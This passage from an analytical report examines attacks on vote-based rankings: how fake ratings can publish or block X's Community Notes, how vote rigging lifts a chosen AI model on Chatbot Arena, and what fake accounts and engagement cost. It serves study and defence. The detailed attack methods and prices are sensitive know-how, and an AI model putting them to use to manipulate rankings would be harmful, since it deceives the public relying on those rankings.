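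Raters need an account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. X also admits applicants in random order, a few each week, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Someone who applies with ten accounts can't choose when each one can start voting.

### How a note gets its score

X's core model predicts the rating that each user will give each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The formula, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out, is:

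predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline that applies to every rating, currently about 0.17.
- i_u is the user's friendliness, meaning how readily that user calls notes helpful. The average is also about 0.17.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint, a position on a single line that runs roughly from −1 to 1.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint, a position on the same line.
- i_n is the note's score, which represents how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.

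The product f_u × f_n is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, without any information about anyone's politics, and places users who often agree close together.

The software chooses all these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so when a shared viewpoint can explain why people like a note, the model attributes most of their support to that viewpoint, and little of it counts toward the score.

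X publishes a note if its score is at least 0.40 and it meets several other conditions. One is that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

### An example with two camps

Suppose camp A has a viewpoint of −0.5, camp B has a viewpoint of +0.5, and everyone has average friendliness. Subtracting 0.17 for the baseline and 0.17 for friendliness leaves 0.66 for a "helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "not helpful" one. The model then plots these values against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height at zero, halfway between the camps, is the note's score.

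The table applies X's penalties to four invented notes, keeping the raters' own numbers fixed.

| Ratings from camp A | Ratings from camp B | Share helpful | Score | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 helpful | None | 100% | 0.29 | No |
| 1,000 helpful | 10 not helpful | 99% | 0.20 | No |
| 50 helpful | 30 helpful, 20 not helpful | 80% | 0.42 | Yes |
| 5 helpful | 5 helpful | 100% | 0.35 | No |

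The first note has a thousand supporters and no opponents, but all the supporters are at one end of the line, in camp A. The model can therefore account for their votes with a smaller penalty by tilting the line than by raising it, and the note scores 0.29. In the second case, ten opponents from camp B add evidence for the tilt and lower the score to 0.20. Increasing the number of camp A supporters to a million would not change either score.

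The third note has a much lower share of helpful ratings, but it passes because most of camp B found it helpful. The fourth fails because it has too few ratings, though everyone who rated it found it helpful. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero, which real ratings have to outweigh.

The model is less strict with a group near the middle. If the thousand supporters in the first case had viewpoints of −0.1 instead of −0.5, the note would score 0.62 and its viewpoint would be within the limit. X closes this gap by also requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero.

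Community Notes treats blocs in almost the opposite way to STV, which guarantees a place to any bloc above the quota. It can reject an item that 99% of voters support. A trending list that copied this rule would resist one-sided campaigns but leave out subjects that matter to only one part of the public. It would also need a new kind of vote, because users can't register disapproval by posting a hashtag.

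The rule also depends on identifying the relevant division among raters. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion on Meta's plan to extend its version of the system beyond the United States, reports an expert's warning that a country may be divided between liberals and conservatives while its raters disagree mainly about memes or a football star. The software would then look for agreement between raters who differ on those subjects, and a note that offended a political or ethnic minority could still qualify. Adding more dimensions to the model might help, but Selvam and colleagues point out that it could then start looking for agreement across differences in humour or writing style.

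### Accounts that only look diverse

A bridging rule relies on the assumption that accounts that look different belong to people who think differently. Selvam and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is false. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. The experiments used recorded data and did not affect the live site.

They found that one person's accounts can be made to look diverse. If such accounts all rate the same note helpful, the model treats them as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues then took notes less than two weeks old from X's records of January 2025 and calculated the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift each one over 0.40. (X fixes a note's status after two weeks.)

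The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift. The lower figures assume the range of viewpoints that fake accounts reached in a simulation, and the higher figures assume the full range among real raters.

| Score before the attack | Narrower range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05, rated "not helpful" | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
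| Below 0.24, the lower half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40, all notes under the threshold | 27.2% | 31.6% |

As with STV, the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how much genuine support an item already has. Ten accounts can't publish a note that most people reject, but they can publish nearly a third of all the notes under the threshold. Notes closest to 0.40 may be good ones that just need a few more ratings, so the figure for the lower half is a better guide to how easily an attacker could publish a poor note.

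Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack with ten ratings costs $30.50. Ten phone numbers cost $3 each for a month, and ten ratings cost 5 cents each, based on ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage. A first attack would cost more, because accounts can't rate until they are six months old, and paying for ten numbers over that time would cost $180. The estimate also leaves out the work of making the accounts look diverse. But an attacker who used the same accounts on many notes would pay less per note.

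### The safeguards outside the test

The test covered only the core model, and X has several other defences:

- X searches for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. It can discard their ratings, or recompute scores without them to see which notes change most. Selvam and colleagues consider this the defence best suited to the attack, because a group that works together on many notes leaves a clearer pattern each time.
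- X recomputes every score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does badly has to wait for more ratings. This catches fake accounts only if their owner uses them heavily.
- The requirement of four helpful ratings from each side stops a camp near the middle from publishing notes alone. It is little use against accounts that already appear to come from both sides.

A published note also attracts new raters, who may vote it down again. The calculation assumed that only the attacker added ratings, so it shows how weak the core model is on its own, but not how often an attack would succeed on X. Selvam and colleagues give no success rate against all the defences together.

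### Asking a random sample

Ten accounts can be enough because contributors choose which notes to rate. An attacker can send all ten to the same note, while most honest contributors never see it.

X has added a check that removes much of this advantage. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now computes a second score from the requested ratings alone, and doesn't publish a note if the two scores differ by too much.

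Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about a note. An attacker with ten accounts has less than a 10% chance that any of them will be asked. To get ten requests on average, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, which raises the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. Even with 1,000 accounts, the attacker might get only six or seven requests by chance. A 95% chance of at least ten would take nearly 1,600 accounts.

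When Community Notes raters are sampled at random, an attacker who wants to control a given share of the sample needs the same share of all contributors, even if few contributors would have voted without being asked. Counting silent users was meant to protect trending topics in the same way.

The 1% is only an illustration, and Selvam and colleagues don't say how large X's samples are. Requested ratings seem to be scarce. Laprevotte compared two sets of over 11,000 notes each that X did not publish but alternative rules would have. Only 5.5% of the notes in one set and 28.8% in the other had the three requested ratings he needed to judge their quality. With so few ratings, a large gap between the two scores may be due to chance.

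The check can also only keep a note with fake support off the site, not restore a good note that fake opponents have voted down.

### Why a high threshold helps people who want to block

The threshold of 0.40 makes opposition count for more than support. If a note appeals equally to both sides, viewpoint plays no part, and the note reaches the threshold only if its ratings average more than 0.40, by a margin that shrinks as the number of ratings grows. A "helpful" rating from an average user is worth 0.66, which is 0.26 above the threshold, while a "not helpful" rating is worth −0.34, which is 0.74 below it. It therefore takes almost three supporters to offset one opponent.

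If the threshold were 0.16, one supporter would cancel out one opponent, but at 0.50 it would take more than five supporters. X applies the 0.50 threshold to notes that many raters have marked with specific complaints, such as unreliable sources.

For example, suppose 50 people from each camp rate a note and 40 in each find it helpful. The note scores 0.42, so X can publish it. If two accounts on each side then rate it "not helpful", the score drops to just under 0.40 and the note comes down, even though 80 of the 100 genuine raters supported it. X makes this slightly harder by letting some published notes stay up until they fall below 0.39.

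In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated blocking on a much larger scale. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and distributed 1.8 million ratings among them in a pattern copied from X's data. They set each note's true helpfulness in advance, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do with real notes. Some raters were saboteurs, who usually marked notes good enough to publish as "not helpful" and rated the rest honestly.

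When about 12% of raters always did this, even without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes. When they did it only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to cause the same failure.

X has a filter that is meant to catch saboteurs. It ignores raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the eventual verdicts on the notes. The filter removed nearly all the saboteurs when there were few of them. At around 12%, however, they began to change the verdicts, so enough of their ratings matched for them to pass the filter.

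In another version, the saboteurs targeted only notes with one political slant. Saboteurs had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of these notes, perhaps because each one rated half of the notes honestly. The other side's notes were unaffected. The share of targeted notes published fell from around 20% to 1%, and most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

Saboteurs could block notes more easily when honest raters were divided. Saboteurs making up between 5% and 19% of raters could block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised people were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

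These percentages are close to the 2018 claim's one in eleven, but they measure something different. About 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so twelve per cent is about 138,000 people and an eleventh is about 105,000. Truong and colleagues' saboteurs needed such large numbers because they were trying to block thousands of notes at once while voting no more often than anyone else. An attacker targeting a single note can use every account on it and may need only a handful.

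The simulated raters also behaved exactly as X's model assumes, with one number for friendliness and one for viewpoint, whereas real people are more complicated. Truong and colleagues regard their simulation as the most basic test the algorithm should pass, and expect the algorithm to do worse when people disagree along several dimensions.

The Oversight Board advised Meta not to begin its expansion of Community Notes in countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks. It warned that such networks could use the notes themselves for manipulation. Meta had given the Board some figures in confidence but not the detailed data needed to test its system, so the advice relies largely on research about X.

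### What strictness costs honest users

Few notes ever appear. Mohammadi and colleagues studied the programme's first four years and found that only 8.3% of notes reached "helpful" status, while 87.7% still needed more ratings. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% received a helpful one. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, more than any other post, but none reached "helpful" status.

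Successful notes took 26 hours on average to be published. Mohammadi and colleagues count from when someone wrote the note, whereas Laprevotte, who reports that 9% of notes were published, counts from the original post. Either way, most of the audience has already seen the post by then. Another study that Mohammadi and colleagues review found an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of the people who would ever see it.

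Not all of the missing notes are a loss, since some are wrong and many only argue that a post needs no note. But an accurate note on a divisive subject can also fail because one side won't approve it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election never appeared. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* similarly argues that such programmes fail on divisive topics because people with different motives have to agree before anyone sees the note.

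Disagreement is only part of the reason. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm missed just 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater was honest and rated every note. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed 30% to 40% even under favourable assumptions. It missed over 80% when some raters were much more generous than others.

The penalty that starts each note with about nine ratings of zero adds to this. Suppose again that a note appeals equally to both camps. It needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40 if every rater finds it helpful, 36 if 84% do, and 72 if 79% do.

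Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that met all the core model's other conditions. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Waiting to publish a note gives honest opponents time to respond and makes a few quick fake votes less useful. Even so, in late 2025 X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

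### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes judging a new note against X's past decisions. If X has already published several notes on weaker evidence, it should publish the new one without waiting for more ratings.

The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each side of the line: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. Support and opposition depend on how far each rating departs from that user's usual ratings, up to a cap that limits any one account's influence.

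A note qualifies if it passes four tests:

1. On all eight measures, it does at least as well as five or more notes that X has published.
2. No note that X rated "not helpful" does at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support is at least as strong as about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass the first three tests if one more user, on either side, opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

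The fourth test ensures that one more opposing rating could not overturn a decision. For example, a note might match exactly five published notes but have only slightly less opposition than one of them. One more strong objection would leave it with four matches, so the rule delays publication. The test removed 53% of the notes that reached it. Without it, the rule would have published many more notes of lower quality.

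Laprevotte also proves that an extra favourable rating can never make a note lose its place. X's score lacks this property. If a user is so friendly that their "helpful" rating is worth only 0.38, that rating can lower a note from the 0.40 threshold to below it.

The guarantee covers only one added rating and assumes that the system's model of each rater and its list of past decisions stay the same. It therefore offers no protection against someone who has already made several accounts look diverse.

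Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes that users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 that X had not. Of the notes that both published, the rule published 69% first. Its median lead was 0.9 hours, which is small compared with the average delay of 26 hours. The mean lead was 9.3 hours because X had taken very long to publish some notes.

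Laprevotte judged the notes' quality using ratings that X had requested from random contributors, which he had kept out of the replay. These contributors found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92% for notes that both X and the rule published. About a third of the notes that the rule added early would no longer have qualified once all the ratings were in, so X would have to keep checking them.

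Lowering X's threshold to publish a similar number of extra notes gave worse results than the precedent rule. Loosening X's newer scoring model did slightly better than the rule, at least on the notes where the two disagreed and there were enough requested ratings.

Laprevotte suggests using precedents alongside X's rule and publishing any note that passes either. This makes a note harder to block, since it has to fail both, but gives anyone promoting a note two chances. Laprevotte measured the effect on 10,000 notes of each kind, using accounts with an established rating history. The last column adds a requirement that a note still qualify without one of its strongest supporting ratings.

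| Attack | X's core model alone | With precedents | With precedents and the further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account blocks a note | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 5 accounts block a note | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| 20 accounts block a note | 92.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| 1 account promotes a note | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 accounts promote a note | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| 20 accounts promote a note | 66.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |

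Under the core model, a single account could block almost a quarter of published notes but promote only one pending note in 500. This imbalance is to be expected, since one opponent outweighs nearly three supporters at the threshold. Precedents reduce the imbalance by making blocking harder and promotion easier. The further test limits the increase in promotion, but it cuts the number of added notes to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes.

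The simulation left out several of X's filters and the check against requested ratings, so these success rates are probably too high for the live site. They still suggest that changing the publication rule matters mainly against very small groups, since all three versions usually failed against 20 established accounts.

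## Measured costs: how many votes move a ranking and what accounts cost

A threshold deters an attacker only if reaching it costs more than the place in the ranking is worth to them. Laprevotte counted the accounts needed to attack a Community Note but didn't price them. To price an attack, we need to know how many votes it takes to move an item in the ranking and what sellers charge for accounts and votes.

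### Moving a model up a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two models chosen at random answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer. Two research teams added invented votes to records of about 1.7 million real ones, without changing the live ranking.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker trying to promote one model. They assumed the attacker had software that could identify that model's answers with 95% accuracy. The attacker votes for the model whenever the software detects it and otherwise doesn't vote.

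| Change in rank | Votes added | Questions the attacker had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of the votes on record. Models that already had many votes were harder to move. Pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 votes, because it already had about 77,500.

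The attacker had to ask far more questions than you would expect from the number of votes, because any one model appeared in only about one pair in 65. Random pairing therefore protects the ranking just as random requests for ratings protect Community Notes, by preventing attackers from choosing where to vote.

### Why votes on other models count

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that this protection is weaker than it looks. Their simulated attacker also voted on pairs that didn't include the chosen model.

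These votes matter because each model's score on Chatbot Arena depends on the strength of its opponents, which depends on the strength of theirs. Chatbot Arena gives each model a strength, and a model with three times another's strength is expected to win three votes against the other for every one it loses. A program sets all the strengths together to fit the recorded votes as closely as possible.

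Suppose model A has won 75 of 100 votes against B, C has won 80 of 100 against D, and B and D have won 50 each against each other. B and D are equally strong, so A has three times D's strength, C has four times, and C ranks above A. Then 17 new votes, none involving A or C, favor B over D. B now has 67 wins to D's 50, which makes it 1.34 times as strong as D. A is still three times as strong as B, so it is now 4.02 times as strong as D and overtakes C.

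Min and colleagues added 20,000 votes to the real records. The chosen model rose an average of four places when the attacker voted only for it, and about ten when the attacker used every vote. It rose five or six places even when it never appeared. Including up to 100,000 honest votes at the same time changed the result by about one place.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but in this test each place gained took about 2,000 votes on average.

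Under STV, votes for one item can change which of its rivals drops out and where that rival's votes go. A simple count of posts doesn't link items in this way.

### Which defences helped

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into accounts, individual actions and one-off preparation. On a site without defences, a single account could carry out the whole attack for about $440, nearly all of it for software to recognise the models. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, including bot detection, and its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking when the paper appeared.

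Limiting each account's activity may add little to this cost. If an account could ask only 50 questions, the climb from fifth place to first would take 4,120 accounts, which would cost $412 at ten cents each. Making each action expensive works better. If the site refused repeated questions, the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 on new recognition software for each question, and the same climb would cost about $453,000. But refusing repeated questions wouldn't stop a company that had hidden a recognisable mark in its own model's answers.

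Min and colleagues tested ways to catch suspicious votes. One rule discarded the next 200 votes from any account that made the same choice 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the places gained by an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. A statistical test caught less predictable attackers by comparing their votes with normal voting. However, when one kind of attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

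Another defence discards votes for a model that past results suggest should lose. At its strictest setting, it reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. But it also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the strictest setting removes the 25% of honest votes that favour the weaker model.

Huang and colleagues also tried publishing slightly inaccurate scores. This exposed attackers who copied the published ranking to make their votes look normal, but it also made the ranking less accurate for ordinary readers.

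### What an account costs

Most large websites ask new users for a phone number and send it a code by text message. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks this market's daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

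The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Platform | Price per verification | Country | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.10 | Russia | $0.08 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
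| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Prices also vary by platform within a country. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, suggested that stricter vetting might explain the difference and called X "quite lax".

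According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights its average prices by the number of verifications on sale, so large stocks of cheap numbers pull the averages down. A cheap number may also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average. Virtual numbers often fail because platforms can recognise them, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

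Account prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the month before national elections. These apps show users' phone numbers, so an attacker needs local numbers. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass for a user in another. Accounts registered abroad can also pass as local on a national trending list that counts users by the location they claim.

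### What bought engagement costs and how long it lasts

An attacker can also buy votes without buying accounts. In late 2025, NATO StratCom COE researchers bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for posts on seven platforms (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 of these interactions.

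Views were the cheapest, with €10 buying 156,000 on X. At that rate, 400 views would cost less than three cents, so a threshold of 400 raw views would give a site almost no protection. Comments cost more, at about 0.7 cents each in a separate test where €121 bought 17,442 comments on advertisements. Sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as ordered on Instagram, but none on TikTok.

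Ready-made accounts cost about 1.3 euro cents on X and 0.8 on Instagram, compared with 71.5 on VKontakte, a Russian social network. The X price is well below the index's average for phone verification alone, perhaps because sellers use the cheapest phone numbers available.

The researchers checked the fake accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
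|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

The report gives two figures for TikTok's engagement. For X, the summary's figure of about half understates the 82% of accounts in the detailed results.

On average, platforms removed half of the accounts, up from 13% in the previous year's test. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its votes, as VKontakte and Bluesky show. A trending list that changes every fifteen minutes also needs much faster detection, because removing accounts weeks later makes the next attack more expensive but can't undo the attention that the last one attracted.

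### Accounts run by language models

Language models make it cheaper to give a fake account plausible activity. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4o wrote posts, other software made pictures and videos, and a commercial tool published everything. Once set up, the system ran without human intervention. They could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for €10.

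The same report includes an analysis of fake accounts by Cyabra, a company that studies them. Older fake accounts mostly interacted with one another, which made them easier to find. Newer ones use AI to write comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and classed 22% as fake. That figure depends on how well Cyabra can tell fake accounts from real ones.

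NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes the shift towards AI-run accounts as a fundamental transformation of online disinformation. This shift could weaken defences that look for copied text or isolated clusters. It could also weaken systems such as SumUp, which rely on links between users, if genuine users follow these accounts back.

An attacker who uses a language model to write text still has to obtain any phone numbers or identity documents that fake accounts require. Ten fake ratings on Community Notes would cost an estimated $30.50, of which $30 is for phone numbers, so a model that did the labour for free would save only 50 cents. It would save more by making the accounts look diverse, a cost the estimate left out.

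Digg, the news site whose old votes Tran and colleagues analysed, tried to return in 2026 with a public test that lasted from 14 January to 14 March (TechSpot, 2026). In a closing letter quoted by 9to5Mac, chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed AI agents and automated accounts. He wrote that spammers quickly noticed that Google still valued links from Digg, so a post there could be worth more to them than the readers it attracted.

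In another part of the letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), Mezzell said Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside tools, but "none of it was enough". In the quoted passages, he doesn't say how many accounts used language models or how many votes were fake. The passages show that a site built on votes considered its bot problem serious enough to justify closing.

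### The price of a place on a list of ten

The table shows the estimated cost of getting an item that no genuine user supports onto a list of ten. The low price is for a US number on X, and the high price is the Japanese average across platforms. The voter counts come from the Twitter data of Chakraborty and colleagues. The STV estimates are for the case where every genuine voter ranks the item last.

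| Support required | New accounts needed | Cost at $0.08 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 supporters | 400 | $32 | $1,972 |
| Quota of 7,800 active voters | About 780 | $62 | $3,845 |
| Quota of 780,000 active voters | About 78,000 | $6,240 | $384,540 |
| Quota of all 15 million users | About 1.5 million | $120,000 | $7.4 million |

The two rows for active voters use the low and high estimates from the 1% sample of posts.

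At the low price, an attacker could meet the threshold of 400 for less than many people spend on dinner. Counting everyone instead of only the 7,800 active voters in the sample multiplies the cost by almost 2,000, while switching from the cheap numbers to the expensive ones multiplies it by about 60.

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on what a place in the ranking is worth. Advertising gives a rough benchmark, since it also buys attention. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues got 206,234 views from advertisements that cost €130, a rate of about 1.6 million views per €1,000. To match that value, the cheapest attack in the table would have to bring as much attention as tens of thousands of ad views, and the cheapest attack on a quota of all users would need the equivalent of well over 100 million.

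A political campaign might pay more for a trend than for advertisements, because a trend looks like evidence of public support. Attackers can spend less if their item already has genuine supporters. If it has 300, the other 100 needed to reach 400 cost $8 at the low price.

### Reuse, detection and supply

The table's costs assume each account is used in only one attack, but attackers can reuse accounts. If someone buys 1.5 million accounts for $120,000 and uses them to win one place a day for five weeks, each place costs about $3,400. If the site finds and removes the accounts after the first attack, that one place costs the full $120,000. Fast detection therefore raises the price of each place as well as protecting the list. Attackers who use stolen accounts may avoid the phone charge, because the owners have already passed the check.

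The largest attack, which needs 1.5 million accounts, may also be impossible at the listed price. That is 50 times the number of accounts that delivered the engagement in the NATO test, and seven times the number Elmas found attacking Turkish trends over seven years. The University of Cambridge reports that sellers keep millions of American and British verifications in stock, but these are spread across hundreds of platforms. An order for 1.5 million on one platform could exhaust the supply or push up the price. So many new accounts would also be hard to hide on a site with 15 million users. Supply and concealment are unlikely to be much of a problem for an attack that needs only 400 accounts.

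Governments can restrict supply as well. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, though those based in Russia still offered foreign ones. In August 2026, India began enforcing a limit of nine mobile connections per person, or six in some regions (Kapoor, 2026, *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). If a site accepted only one account per Indian number, 400 accounts would require numbers registered to at least 45 people.

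### What identity checks cost genuine users

A site could raise the price of an extra vote much further by requiring official identification. The NATO researchers left VKontakte out of their advertising test because it required complicated government identity checks. But Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, argue that requiring identification would doom most online services, because people fear identity theft or want to remain anonymous. Users who refused would also lose their vote, which is a problem for a list that promises to represent all users.

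Milder checks also affect genuine users. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous, because many people may share one address. A phone check costs most people nothing, since they already have a number, but Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. People may also doubt that the checks help. After India ordered messaging apps to tie accounts to SIM cards, the Esya Centre, a think tank, surveyed businesses and consumers. EconoTimes' *India Businesses Doubt SIM Binding Will Improve Messaging Security* (2026) reports that 81% of the businesses and 59% of the consumers didn't expect the rule to make the apps meaningfully safer.

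Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to check fewer people. If option A leads option B by 600 votes to 400, the site asks 401 of A's voters to identify themselves. If they all give valid, distinct identities, A wins and nobody else has to identify themselves. Otherwise, the site removes the votes of those who didn't respond and starts again.

A list with ten places and a threshold of 400 could use a similar method. The site would need to confirm 400 supporters for each item, or at most 4,000 people in total if everyone responded. But many genuine supporters would ignore the request, especially if they had only fifteen minutes to answer. The check also wouldn't stop organised volunteers. The 416 people who posted the prewritten messages about Narendra Modi could have passed it and still met the threshold.
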